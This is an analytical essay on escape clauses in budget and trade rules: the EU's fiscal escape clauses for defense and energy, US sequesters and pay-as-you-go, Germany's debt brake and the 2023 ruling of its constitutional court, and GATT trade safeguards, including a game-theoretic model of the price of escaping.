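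The states had valid grounds for using the clause in 2020 and 2021, but by 2023 they were still using it after those grounds had gone, without legal consequences. The clause had therefore become a loophole by the definition used here, although no state had to make a false claim. It had no end date, so it continued while the institution that could have proposed ending it preferred to wait. The Council next opened deficit procedures in July 2024, against seven states.

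### The 2024 rules

Regulation 2024/1263 rewrote the general clause and added a separate one for individual states. Under either clause, a government gets permission to exceed its net expenditure path, the ceiling the Council sets on growth in that state's public spending. The table draws on the text published by the Council of the EU.

| | General clause, 2011 | General clause, 2024 | National clause, 2024 |
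|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Severe downturn in the euro area or the Union | The same | Exceptional circumstances outside the state's control, with a major impact on its public finances |
| Who starts it | Unclear; the Commission did in 2020 | The Commission | The state, followed by the Commission |
| Who decides | Unclear for states outside the deficit procedure; all the ministers did in 2020 | The Council | The Council |
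| First period | No limit | One year | Any period that the Council sets |
| Renewal | Unnecessary | Up to a year at a time, if the downturn persists | Up to a year at a time, at the state's request, if the circumstances persist |

The main change is that both clauses now lapse if nobody acts. If this rule had applied in 2020, the Council would have needed to find in 2022, and again in 2023, that a severe downturn was still under way. Ministers might have voted for that anyway, but they would have had to endorse a claim that contradicted the published figures.

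The regulation also adds scrutiny of the decision. The Fiscal Board must give an opinion before the Council extends the general clause, and the Commission must send the European Parliament its analysis showing that public finances will remain sustainable. The Council is expected to follow the Commission's recommendations or explain publicly why it has not.

However, the Board's opinion is not binding, and the regulation doesn't require one when the Council first activates the general clause, or at any stage for the national clause. The regulation also doesn't limit the number of renewals. The most important gap turned out to be the permitted length of the national clause's first period. The Council must set a time limit for it, but the text allows that limit to be several years.

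### Nineteen national clauses for defense

The Council has used the national clause for most of the EU, but has not used the new general clause. In March 2025 the Commission invited all member states to apply for the national clause together, so that they could spend more on defense in response to Russia's war against Ukraine, according to a Council of the EU recommendation. On 8 July the finance ministers activated the clause for 15 states (Tidey, 2025). Germany followed, then Austria in February 2026 and Spain in June. Italy became the nineteenth on 9 November 2026 (Bonini, 2026, *Difesa ed energia, anche il Consiglio approva la flessibilità di spesa*).

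Each state using the clause may exceed its spending path by up to 1.5% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2028, as long as the excess comes from higher defense spending. The Commission measures the increase from 2021, or from 2024 for some countries (Heimberger 2026, *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires*). The Commission and the Council may also decide not to open a deficit procedure against a state whose deficit passes 3% of GDP because of this spending.

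It is debatable whether the clause's stated condition was met. Russia's invasion was exceptional and outside the control of EU governments, but the regulation also requires a major impact on the state's public finances, and in several countries the impact had so far been small. Heimberger's figures show that between 2021 and 2024 defense spending stayed about level in Slovakia, Portugal and Spain and fell in Greece, Bulgaria and Italy, but it rose from 2.0% to 3.7% of GDP in Estonia. For many of the 19, the clause allowed spending that the government was about to choose, whereas an escape clause usually covers a cost already incurred. Governments would answer that the threat left them little choice and that they should not have to wait for the bills before asking for relief, which is fair if they then spend the money on defense.

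The joint invitation also turned a clause for individual emergencies into something close to a general one. The actual general clause was unavailable because there was no severe downturn. It would also have lasted only one year, and renewing it would have required an opinion from the European Fiscal Board. By approving the national clauses one by one, the Council gave 19 states four years of leeway without a renewal or a Board opinion. The European Fiscal Board (2026) called this an "extensive interpretation" of the clause. In a statement the Board published in June 2025, its chair, Pieter Hasekamp, had warned that the allowance should not become "a backdoor for broader fiscal loosening".

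Defense spending will probably need to stay high after 2028. If Europe has to stay better armed, its governments will face the extra costs for decades. The Board therefore advised them to plan, before the clause expires, for permanently higher spending. Heimberger likewise argues that governments that keep up the spending after 2028 will have to raise taxes or cut other spending.

### The energy extension of 2026

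Energy prices had soared because of the war in the Middle East, so in June 2026 the Commission let states ask to use part of their defense allowance for measures that reduce dependence on fossil fuels, according to its *2026 Spring Semester Package presents a roadmap for advancing economic resilience* (2026). This spending is limited to 0.3% of GDP in any one year and 0.6% in total from 2026 to 2028. Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility* (2026) notes that it comes out of the existing 1.5%, so the overall ceiling did not rise.

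Hasekamp called the proposal a "bad signal" in Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility*, because it implied that the EU could reinterpret its rules whenever a new crisis broke out. Euronews' *IMF warns against further relaxation of euro area fiscal rules* (2026) reported that the International Monetary Fund also warned against relaxing the rules further. The objection has merit, since insulating buildings or building wind farms has little to do with the reason the Council gave for activating the clause in 2025. But the energy shock was just as much outside governments' control, and a state could have made a separate case for it under the same article.

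Few governments took up the offer. By mid-September only Italy and Greece had applied, according to Euractiv's *Crise énergétique*. In December the Spanish trade union UGT (2026) also listed Portugal. Analysts told Euractiv that governments were more afraid of the bond market than of the EU's rules, because borrowing costs had reached their highest level since 2008. Mujtaba Rahman of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said governments feared that investors would punish them, especially if they used the clause when others did not. The Commission said few had applied because some states could pay for such measures within their existing budgets.

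If the analysts are right, lenders were restraining governments in a way that the clause does not. Heavily indebted states have the most reason to want relief, but they also have the most to fear from lenders if they ask for it. Heimberger suggests this is why Portugal has made little use of its defense allowance. The joint invitation of 2025 made asking less risky, because investors learn little about any one state when 15 use a clause on the same day.

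Italy applied to use the clause despite its debt. *Clausola salvaguardia Nec Italia* (2026) reports that the Council's approval lets Italy spend up to an extra 0.6% of GDP a year on defense and energy in 2027 and 2028. This is less than half the general ceiling.

### Spain and the limits

Spain offers the best evidence so far on whether the limits work. It requested the clause in April 2026, long after most of the others. In September the Fiscal Board called the growth in Spanish defense spending "very limited" and doubted that the allowance was justified, because most of the overspending was on other things (Ponce de León, 2026, *Bruselas advierte a España por solicitar la cláusula de salvaguarda del déficit*). Defense spending had risen by only 0.1% of GDP between 2024 and 2025 (Quintanilla, 2026, *Europa cuestiona la flexibilidad fiscal para defensa presentada por España*). The Board also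 objected that Spain had requested the clause at the last minute to avoid a debt procedure (El Español, 2026, *La AIReF europea reprocha a Sánchez superar el techo de gasto pactado*).

If the Board was right, Spain tried to use the clause as a loophole, and the Council let Spain activate it. But activation did not excuse the overspending. The Council's recommendation for Spain leaves the amounts open until the final budget figures are available, "to ensure that the additional flexibility is used only for its intended purpose" (Council of the EU). A government therefore gets credit only for what it has spent on defense, up to the ceiling.

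According to UGT, the Commission projected that Spain's accumulated spending in 2026 would exceed its path by 1.2% of GDP. The excess had been 0.7% in June, and it grew largely because the government cut taxes and paid out aid to soften the rise in energy prices. After a 0.3% allowance for higher defense spending, the excess was 0.9%, above the 0.6% that the rules tolerate. For 2027 the Commission expected the gap to reach 1.3%, even after the defense allowance (Barrionuevo, 2026, *Bruselas pide a España corregir el desvío del gasto público*). On 24 November the Commission warned Spain that it might face a deficit procedure in spring 2027 (Euronews, 2026, *Bruselas abre la puerta a un expediente a España*).

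This is a better result than in 2022 and 2023, when the Commission had no targets to compare a government's spending with. The allowance did not keep Bulgaria out of a deficit procedure either. The clause also gives only limited relief. Austria was already in the procedure when it got the clause, and its extra spending still counts toward the official deficit, which may keep it in the procedure for longer.

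The clause's ceiling has been easy to respect so far. The Brussels Times' *EU flags Bulgaria’s budget deficit as excessive, sharpens fiscal scrutiny* gives a projection for EU defense spending of 2.0% of GDP in 2027, up from an average of 1.3% in 2021. That expected rise is less than half of what the clause allows. The permitted purpose has been easier to expand than the ceiling, since the Commission added energy to defense after only a year. UGT urged Spain to claim energy measures, which it said could close the remaining 0.3% for 2026. A second permitted purpose therefore gives a government constrained by the first limit another way to stay under the threshold.

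Use of the clause does not reveal all fiscal pressure. In the summer, several national fiscal watchdogs reported that they no longer found their governments' medium-term debt and deficit plans credible, even where the governments formally complied with their spending paths (Network of EU Independent Fiscal Institutions' *European Fiscal Monitor* (2026)).

The time limit remains untested. As of early December 2026 the Council had not extended any state's clause beyond 2028, and it had no reason to because it had granted four years at the start. Each extension can last at most a year and requires a request from the state and a finding that the exceptional circumstances persist. Some of the relief will continue without a vote, because payments after 2028 still qualify if the government signed the defense contract in time. For the rest, governments that have not planned for the end of the clause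 will have to raise taxes, cut spending or request another year. Requests will go to the Council, where 19 of the 27 governments have used the clause themselves.

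## Automatic budget rules in the United States and Germany

The EU's deficit procedure usually advanced only when ministers voted for the next step. In 1985 the US Congress tried the opposite default, under which spending would fall automatically if the deficit was going to be too large, unless Congress passed a law to prevent it. The EU later used the same kind of default for fines, through reverse majority voting, and snapback applies it to lifted sanctions. Germany put a reversed default in its constitution, which forbids the federal government to borrow more than a small amount unless parliament declares an emergency.

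### How a sequester works

The automatic cut in the United States, called a sequester, cancels money that Congress has already granted, by a uniform percentage within each broad category of spending. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, calculates how much spending is subject to cuts, the total reduction required and the percentage needed to reach it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Mandatory Spending Sequester Through FY2033* (2026). The president must then order the cut, without a vote in Congress.

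President Trump signed the latest order on April 3, 2026, for the fiscal year beginning that October. It cuts 8.3% from $35 billion of defense spending, 2% from $1,369 billion of spending on Medicare (health insurance for older people) and a few other health programs, and 5.7% from $139 billion of other spending. The cuts total $38.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 Mandatory Spending Sequester* (2026).

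These cuts apply only to mandatory spending, which continues under standing laws without a yearly vote. The law exempts about three quarters of that spending, including Social Security pensions and veterans' benefits. The exemptions protect people who depend on the payments, but they also weaken the threat of cuts, because defenders of an exempt program have little reason to make a deal to avoid the sequester.

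### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings

The first sequester law was the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 1985, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its three Senate sponsors. It set a ceiling on the deficit that fell from $171.9 billion in fiscal 1986 to zero in 1991. If the forecast deficit was too high, a sequester would cut spending automatically, with half of the cuts coming from defense and half from other programs. Senator Phil Gramm later said that the aim was to have the threat of a sequester "force compromise and action", never to trigger one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011).

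The act had an escape clause with measurable grounds. Congress could use a fast procedure to suspend the targets during a war, if forecasters expected the economy to shrink for two consecutive quarters, or if reported growth stayed below 1% for two quarters. It could not use the clause to stop a sequester that had already taken effect.

The U.S. Supreme Court soon struck down the automatic trigger in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). The final figures for the cuts came from the Comptroller General, who headed Congress's auditing agency and whom Congress could remove. The majority held that deciding which cuts the president must make was an executive task, and that Congress could not give such a task to an official it controlled. The targets survived, but the cuts were no longer automatic. Under a fallback in the act, they required a resolution passed by Congress and signed by the president.

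Budget Counsel's *Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law* recounts that Congress passed a joint resolution reaffirming the 1986 cuts after the Supreme Court voided them in *Bowsher v. Synar*. That was easier than voting for new cuts, since agencies had already been operating under these for months.

In September 1987 Congress made the sequester automatic again, moved the trigger to OMB, and loosened the targets. Because OMB works for the president, who is a party to every budget dispute, the law required it to follow the technical methods of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's nonpartisan forecaster, and to explain any differences.

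| Fiscal year | Deficit target set in 1985 | Deficit target set in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion |
| 1991 | 0 | $64 billion |
| 1992 | None set | $28 billion |
| 1993 | None set | 0 |

The economy was growing in 1987, so Congress could not use the recession clause and rewrote the deficit targets instead. The new schedule kept the 1988 target at the 1987 level of $144 billion and lowered it by only $8 billion for 1989. Both budgets were due before the November 1988 election, and the yearly reductions of $36 billion began afterwards.

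OMB and the president carried out three sequesters under the deficit targets. According to *Budget Sequesters* (Keith 2004), the $11.7 billion cut for 1986 stood in full; the $20 billion cut for 1988 lasted from October 20 to December 22, 1987, when a budget agreement replaced it; and a later law reduced the $16.1 billion cut for 1990 to about $4.6 billion. The 1988 case comes closest to what Gramm wanted, but the stock market crash the day before the order took effect also pushed the two parties toward a deal. In the three years with sequesters, the actual deficit exceeded the target by an average of about $60 billion.

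Part of the problem was that the law measured the deficit using a forecast made before the fiscal year began. If the economy then weakened, the law required no further cuts. Congress could also lower the forecast deficit by selling assets or shifting payments to another year.

In 1990 Congress replaced its deficit targets with caps on discretionary spending, the part it approves each year, and a pay-as-you-go rule that required it to offset the cost of new tax cuts or mandatory spending. The new triggers depended on what Congress did, so a recession could not set them off. This avoided the problem German officials complained about in 2003, when they had to answer for a deficit they only partly controlled.

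For most of the 1990s Congress stayed within these limits, sometimes by labeling spending as an emergency. A small breach in 1991 triggered a sequester of $13 for every million dollars. The budget was in surplus from 1998 to 2001, helped a great deal by a strong economy. Once there was a surplus, Congress saw less reason for restraint. It passed special laws to avoid sequesters of $6.8 billion for fiscal 2000 and $10.5 billion for 2001 (Congressional Research Service, *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*, 2001). In December 2002, after deficits had returned, it set all remaining pay-as-you-go balances to zero.

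### The Budget Control Act of 2011

In August 2011 Congress allowed President Obama to raise the federal debt limit by up to $2.4 trillion and, in the same law, set new caps on discretionary spending. A bipartisan joint committee was to find at least another $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress did not enact a plan that saved at least $1.2 trillion by January 15, 2012, automatic cuts would follow.

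Under the law's formula, OMB started with $1.2 trillion and subtracted 18% for the interest the government would save by borrowing less. It spread the remaining $984 billion evenly over nine years, cutting $109.3 billion a year, half from defense and half from everything else. OMB later wrote that the sequester "was never intended to be implemented", but the committee failed to avert it.

Congress postponed the cuts from January 2 to March 1, 2013, and made them $24 billion smaller. On March 1 Obama ordered a sequester of $85 billion. With only seven months of the fiscal year left, agencies had to cut nonexempt programs by about 13% in defense and 9% elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Budget “Sequestration” and Selected Program Exemptions and Special Rules*. Neither party had wanted this result, and it would not have happened under the voting rules the EU had in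 2003.

From 2014, the automatic cuts to discretionary spending took the form of lower caps. Congress raised the caps in laws passed in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The following totals, in billions of dollars, combine the defense and nondefense figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019).

| Fiscal year | Cap in the 2011 law | Cap after the automatic cut | Cap after later deals |
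|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,066 | 973 | 1,012 |
| 2015 | 1,086 | 994 | 1,013 |
| 2016 | 1,107 | 1,015 | 1,066 |
| 2017 | 1,131 | 1,040 | 1,070 |
| 2018 | 1,156 | 1,065 | 1,208 |
| 2019 | 1,182 | 1,092 | 1,244 |
| 2020 | 1,208 | 1,120 | 1,289 |
| 2021 | 1,234 | 1,146 | 1,299 |

Until 2017 the deals restored between a fifth and just over half of each year's automatic cut. From 2018 they restored more than the full cut, so the caps ended up higher than if the trigger had never fired. Congress could also get around the caps by spending on anything that it and the president labeled as an emergency or as overseas military operations. The law did not define those labels or limit how much could be spent under them.

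The reversed default still restrained spending for several years. Raising the caps required a majority in the House, normally 60 of the 100 senators, and the president's signature, so lawmakers who preferred the lower caps could demand something in return for their votes. The deals of 2013 and 2015 raised the defense and nondefense caps equally because neither party would raise the cap on the other's priorities alone. The caps stopped restraining spending when both parties wanted to spend more.

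The cuts to mandatory spending have lasted much longer. They were supposed to end in 2021, but Congress has extended them ten times. They now run through 2032, with a Medicare cut for part of 2033. Budget estimates count each extension as a saving, so lawmakers can use cuts ten years away to offset spending today. The estimated yearly total of these cuts has grown from $16.8 billion in 2013 to $38.2 billion.

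Congress suspended the Medicare cut during the pandemic, from May 2020 to March 2022. The first suspension was due to end in December 2020, and Congress extended it three times. But each extension had an end date, and the full 2% cut returned in July 2022 after three months at 1%. Hospitals and doctors would have liked Congress to end the cut permanently, but Congress did not, presumably because the cut was small and the savings were already counted.

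### The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010

The pay-as-you-go rule returned in 2010 as a permanent law, the U.S. Congress' *Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010* (2010), whose stated purpose was to enforce "budget neutrality" on new tax and mandatory spending laws. OMB keeps two scorecards, one covering five years and the other ten, and charges each law's average annual cost over the period to every year. If either scorecard shows a net cost for the coming year when a session of Congress ends, the president must order a sequester large enough to remove the larger amount.

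No president has ever ordered a sequestration under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) counts $17.07 trillion in budgetary effects that Congress kept off the ten-year scorecard or removed from it between 2010 and 2025.

| Way out | Net cost avoided on the ten-year scorecard | Share |
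|---|---|---|
| Congress called the measure an emergency | $2.04 trillion | 12% |
| The 2010 act itself exempted the policy | $0.36 trillion | 2% |
| A later law excluded costs from the count | $7.83 trillion | 46% |
| A later law set the balance to zero | $6.85 trillion | 40% |

The act had an escape clause for emergencies, and Congress used it for large pandemic relief laws in 2020. But about 86% of the total was excluded through later laws that required no stated reason. The biggest exclusion, $3.9 trillion, was in the law that made most of the Bush-era tax cuts permanent and postponed the 2013 sequester.

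Congress sometimes postponed a sequester before cancelling it. A pandemic relief law passed in March 2021 would have triggered one in early 2022. In December 2021, Congress deferred the balance behind it by a year. It deferred the balance again in December 2022, this time to 2025, and erased it in December 2024.

The tax law of July 2025 tested the rule with a much larger sum, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated at $3.4 trillion over ten years. In *CBO’s Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025), CBO calculated that OMB would have to order a sequester of $415 billion for fiscal 2026. The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act limits the Medicare cut to 4%, or $45 billion, and the other programs open to cuts had only about $120 billion in total. Making the full Medicare cut and taking all the money from the other programs would have covered only about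 40% of the required amount.

On November 12, 2025, in the law that ended a long government shutdown, Congress set both scorecards to zero. By then the balances had reached $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard and $444 billion on the ten-year one, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026). The report also includes an example of the fights over statistics that Weaver predicted. The administration argued that the tax law saved $1.4 trillion, because it thought that extending tax cuts due to expire should not count as a cost. The dispute had no effect on the sequester once the balances were zero.

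Congress stayed within the act by rewriting the score before the trigger could fire. Defenders of pay-as-you-go can argue that the rule still deters some laws before anyone sees them, and that it gives the minority party some power. A Senate majority can pass a tax law with 51 votes through a special budget procedure, but it normally needs 60 to cancel the sequester that follows. In practice the minority has not used this power, because it would share the blame for cutting Medicare. Cuts as large as those threatened in 2025 may be less likely to take effect than smaller ones, since no party wants to be responsible for them.

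### Germany's debt brake

Germany added its debt brake to its constitution, the Basic Law, in 2009. After a transition, the limit on federal borrowing has applied in full since 2016, as Uebelmesser (2023) notes in *Why Karlsruhe rejected the German budget*. The federal government may borrow up to 0.35% of GDP, adjusted to allow more in a downturn and less in a boom. Breaking the limit doesn't trigger an automatic cut, but the Federal Constitutional Court can declare the budget void.

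The escape clause covers natural catastrophes and unusual emergencies that are outside the state's control and seriously harm its finances. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, must approve its use by a majority of all its members, not just those voting, and must adopt a plan to repay the extra debt. A governing coalition normally has that majority, so the main political difficulty comes later, when repayments reduce what future governments can spend.

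The Bundestag declared an emergency for each year from 2020 to 2022 because of the pandemic and then the energy crisis. For 2021 it first authorized about €180 billion of borrowing, then raised this to €240 billion in April. The government did not need the last €60 billion that year. A new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats had just taken office, promising both large climate investments and a return to the normal debt limit in 2023. It moved the unused permission to borrow into a climate fund, to be spent in later years but counted as debt for 2021. The law making this change to the 2021 budget took effect in February 2022, after the budget year had ended.

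All 197 members of the conservative CDU/CSU group challenged the Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021. On November 15, 2023, the Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void, in what Müller (2023) describes as the Court's first ruling on the debt brake. The Court's *Second Supplementary Budget Act 2021 is void* (2023) gives three grounds, each sufficient by itself.

The most important problem was that parliament had not shown how the borrowing was linked to the emergency. The judges accepted that the pandemic was an emergency, left parliament wide discretion over how to respond, and did not ask whether the borrowing was proportionate. But parliament had to give reasons that a court could test for plausibility, and it had to give more detailed reasons the longer the crisis lasted and the more it had already borrowed. The government argued that climate and digital investment would help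 the economy recover from the pandemic. The Court replied that the fund and its programs had existed well before this transfer, and that nobody had explained why the €60 billion had gone unspent or what earlier transfers had achieved.

The other two grounds concerned time. An emergency declaration covers a single budget year, so the government could not carry permission to borrow into later years. Parliament also had to pass a supplementary budget before the year ended. The judges applied both rules strictly, without the discretion they allowed on the economics.

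In the EU, this test would have required the Commission to have better reasons for keeping the general escape clause in 2023 than it had in 2020. It would also have required a new decision every year on the four-year national clauses for defense.

The ruling cost the climate fund €60 billion, some of which the government had already promised to others. It also suited long investment projects badly, because permission to borrow expires each December, and a slow crisis may justify spending over several years. The Court answered that parliament could declare a new emergency whenever the conditions were met again. In December 2023 the Bundestag declared one for that year, to cover about €45 billion, mostly for energy subsidies. This was the fourth year in a row with a declared emergency, but parliament had to vote on it openly and before the year ended.

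In November 2024 Chancellor Olaf Scholz wanted to use the clause again by declaring an emergency over the war in Ukraine, but the finance minister, Christian Lindner, refused. Scholz dismissed Lindner, and the coalition collapsed.

### The constitutional change of 2025

The CDU/CSU won the election of February 2025 after campaigning to keep the debt brake. Within weeks it agreed with the Social Democrats and Greens to loosen the brake. Defense and some other security spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts toward the borrowing limit. A separate fund may borrow up to €500 billion over twelve years for infrastructure and climate protection. The states, which previously could not run structural deficits, may together borrow up to 0.35% of GDP a year.

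Changing the constitution requires a two-thirds majority in both chambers. The three parties had lost their two-thirds majority in the election, so they held the vote in the outgoing Bundestag, a week before the new one met. The Court refused to stop the session, and the change passed on March 18 by 512 votes to 206. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved it three days later.

The parties rewrote the limit while it was binding, in favor of the government it constrained, and their choice of parliament makes the change look worse. But the security situation had changed, since Europeans could no longer be sure of American protection. The parties also said openly what they wanted to borrow for, whereas the 2022 law had presented climate investment as pandemic relief. The Greens made their votes conditional on €100 billion for the climate fund, which was more than the Court had taken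 away from it.

### Self-repeal and judicial review

The American and German ways out differ in what a government has to show as well as in how many votes it needs.

| | US law cancelling a sequester | German emergency clause | German constitutional change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed | House majority, normally 60 senators, president's signature | Majority of all Bundestag members | Two thirds of both chambers |
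| Stated ground | None | Emergency outside the state's control | None |
| Time limit | None required | One budget year | None required |
| Later duty | None | Repayment plan | None |
| Court review of the reasons | No | Yes | Very limited |

Cancelling a US sequester takes more votes than declaring a German emergency. Yet Congress has done it routinely, because it can add one sentence to a law that has to pass anyway, without claiming that anything unusual has happened. A German government has to give reasons for declaring an emergency, and it risks losing the money if those reasons fail in court. This requirement also strengthens any minister who objects, as Lindner did. *Bowsher* settled who could operate the US trigger, but it left Congress free to change or repeal the trigger and did not give American judges a role comparable to that of the German court.

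The democratic argument for letting Congress repeal its own budget rules is that today's voters should not be stuck with a formula an earlier Congress chose, especially one that could wipe out whole programs. But the same power to repeal means the rules give little assurance to anyone relying on them. Germany's higher barrier did not prevent the change in 2025, but it forced the governing parties to bargain with an outside party and left the ordinary limit in place for most other spending.

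Judicial review also depends on someone who is willing and able to sue, and it takes time. The Court ruled 21 months after the 2022 law took effect, and a year before the ruling it had refused to freeze the money. Only the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members can bring this kind of case. In 2022 the CDU/CSU had just over a quarter of the seats. After the 2025 election no opposition party had a quarter, and neither did the Greens and the Left combined. A challenge from within parliament would therefore need votes from the far-right AfD, which both parties refuse to work with.

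## Trade safeguards and the price of an escape

A German government that declares a budget emergency has to give reasons that a court can check. In trade law, a government that uses the main escape clause may also have to compensate the countries it hurts. The clause is Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty in which governments promised to keep tariffs on many goods below agreed levels. If imports of a product surge unexpectedly and seriously injure domestic producers, or threaten to, a government may restrict those imports for as long as necessary. Such a restriction is called a trade safeguard.

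Under Article XIX a government had to consult the exporting countries. If the talks failed, it could impose the safeguard anyway, but the exporters could then withdraw "substantially equivalent" tariff cuts of their own. To prevent that, the government could offer compensation, preferably by lowering its tariffs on other goods those countries sold.

### From Article XIX to the Agreement on Safeguards

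The old clause required little proof. *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products*, a World Trade Organization (WTO) guide to decades of practice, describes a 1951 dispute over American tariffs on women's felt hats. Czechoslovakia complained that the United States had not met the clause's conditions. A working party of governments decided that a change in hat fashion was not unforeseen in itself, but that American officials could not have foreseen how much it would affect competition. The figures on injury were inconclusive, so the working party gave the United States the benefit of the doubt.

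Article XIX also had no fixed time limit. According to the European Community's representative, Australia had by 1982 restricted car imports for seven years, intended to continue for three more, and aimed to reserve 80% of the market for local producers. The Community wanted to retaliate for all the damage since the restrictions began. Australia replied that retaliation could not cover past years. GATT members had the power to disapprove of excessive retaliation but never used it.

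When the WTO took over the trading system in 1995, its new *Agreement on Safeguards* set detailed conditions for using Article XIX.

| Element | Rule since 1995 |
|---|---|
| Import surge | Imports have risen, either in absolute terms or relative to domestic production |
| Injury | The imports, and not some other factor, have caused or clearly threaten a "significant overall impairment" of the domestic industry |
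| Procedure | The government holds a public investigation and publishes its reasoning |
| Scope | The restriction covers imports from every country, apart from small suppliers in the developing world, and goes no further than necessary |
| Duration | At most four years, or eight with an extension, which requires evidence that the industry is adjusting; any restriction planned for more than a year must loosen over time |
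| Repeat use | Not on the same product until as much time has passed as the restriction lasted, and normally at least two years |
| Price | If 30 days of talks bring no agreement on compensation, exporters may suspend equivalent tariff cuts |
| Free period | Exporters may not retaliate for three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the restriction follows the agreement |

The negotiators reduced what a government had to give up to use the escape clause, and raised the standard of proof. They also banned voluntary export restraints, deals in which an exporting country limited its own sales, often under pressure from the importer. Unlike the EU's original general escape clause, a trade safeguard now lapses unless the government extends it.

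### Why an escape needs a price

The model by Rosendorff and Milner, in which each escape carries an agreed penalty, shows why the price matters. Two countries set their tariffs again in every period, with no final period. A government's welfare in one period is

W = CS(t) + γΠ(t, t*) + tM(t),

where t is its own tariff, t* the other country's tariff, CS the benefit to consumers, Π the profits of domestic firms and tM the tariff revenue. The weight γ measures how much political pressure the firms can apply, and it changes unpredictably. It might jump when a cheap foreign competitor appears, or when a declining industry becomes important in an election. Each government knows its own γ for the current period but not the other's, and neither knows what will come later.

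The result is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A government gets its best payoff, D, if it raises its tariff while the other keeps its tariff low, and its worst, S, if the roles are reversed. Each gets P if both keep tariffs low and N in a tariff war. The temptation to raise the tariff is B = D − P, which grows with γ.

Without an escape clause, governments can keep tariffs low by threatening to end cooperation forever after a single violation. If δ is the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one, the threat works in every period only if

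max B < [δ / (1 − δ)] · (P − N),

with P and N averaged over possible future shocks. The left side is the largest temptation that can arise, and the right side is the value of all future cooperation. If a shock is ever large enough to reverse the inequality, the agreement ends for good, even if the pressure on the government would have passed within a year.

An escape clause adds a third option: a government can raise its tariff for one period, pay a cost k and then return to low tariffs without further retaliation from the other side. Let K be the highest cost a government would pay to avoid breaking the agreement permanently. If k is below K, the government complies when the temptation is smaller than k and pays to escape when it is larger, but it never leaves. If k is above K, the government never uses the clause, and complies until a severe shock makes it leave.

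Countries agree on k, the price of using the escape clause, before they know which of them will need it. Nobody has to force a government to pay, because paying keeps its partner's trust. The international institution only has to confirm to the other countries that the government paid.

Suppose a state gains 2 from setting the duty aside in an ordinary year and 30 in a crisis, but loses 20 in future cooperation if it breaches openly. If compliance counts as 0, open breach is worth −18 in an ordinary year and 10 in a crisis.

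| Price of the escape | Value of escaping in an ordinary year | Value of escaping in a crisis | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29 | Escapes every year |
| 10 | −8 | 20 | Complies in ordinary years and escapes in crises |
| 25 | −23 | 5 | Complies in ordinary years and breaches in a crisis |

At a price of 25, the state behaves as if it had no escape clause, because breach is cheaper. At 10, it uses the clause only in a crisis, and nobody has to prove that there is one, because no state would pay 10 to gain 2 in an ordinary year.

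Any price between 2 and 20 has the same effect in this example, but real negotiators would have to guess at the numbers. A price of 3 is too low if the ordinary temptation turns out to be 4, and a price of 19 is too high if a government that expects to lose the next election values future cooperation at only 15. A price well inside the range leaves room for mistakes in both directions.

The example treats what a state loses by breaching as fixed. But if both states escape every year, little cooperation is left to lose, so a very low price for escaping also reduces that loss. The example also ignores the other state's losses. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, too, the payment does not go to the injured country, which still gets its worst payoff. Compensation under the GATT, by contrast, is supposed to make up for the harm.

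Unequal power is another omission. A small country's retaliation barely hurts a large one, so the same clause can carry a heavy penalty for one party and almost none for another. Rosendorff and Milner studied only identical countries, though they expected that governments that industries can easily capture would want a smaller penalty. They also assumed that shocks hit each country independently. In a worldwide recession, many governments would want to escape together, and each would have less reason to fear the others' disapproval. Finally, the example gives the state only one escape clause, whereas a real government can look for another with a smaller penalty.

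### The cheaper way out

Most governments did turn to other measures. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, counts 150 trade safeguards under Article XIX between 1947 and 1994, about three a year. Only 18 of them came in the last eight years of that period, when governments used more than 700 antidumping measures. An antidumping duty is an extra tariff on goods that a foreign firm sells at an unfairly low price, usually one below what it charges at home.

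Antidumping rules were meant to counter unfair competition, but they also help an industry that is just losing to imports. The government owes no compensation and can single out one country's exporters. It can also blame the foreign firm instead of admitting that its own industry has become less competitive. The case often ends with the exporter promising to raise its prices, which reduces imports much as the banned export restraints did.

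American companies showed the same preference. Rosendorff and Milner report that companies never filed more than eleven petitions a year for trade safeguards, whereas petitions against dumping and foreign subsidies reached 92 a year in the early 1980s. Firms might have avoided the safeguard procedure because it seldom worked, since only 13 of 92 cases between 1975 and 1990 led to import relief. Rosendorff and Milner reply that presidents turned industries down because granting relief meant compensating trading partners or facing retaliation. If so, compensation and retaliation still explain, indirectly, why firms filed so few petitions.

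Bown adds that the WTO's penalties made abuse attractive. If a government imposes a dubious antidumping duty and loses the resulting case, the other country may retaliate only up to the level of the harm. The government might have owed about as much if it had used Article XIX honestly, and it has collected the duty in the meantime. Some governments settled such disputes by refunding the duties, as Australia did with Swiss paper, but that only put them back where they had started.

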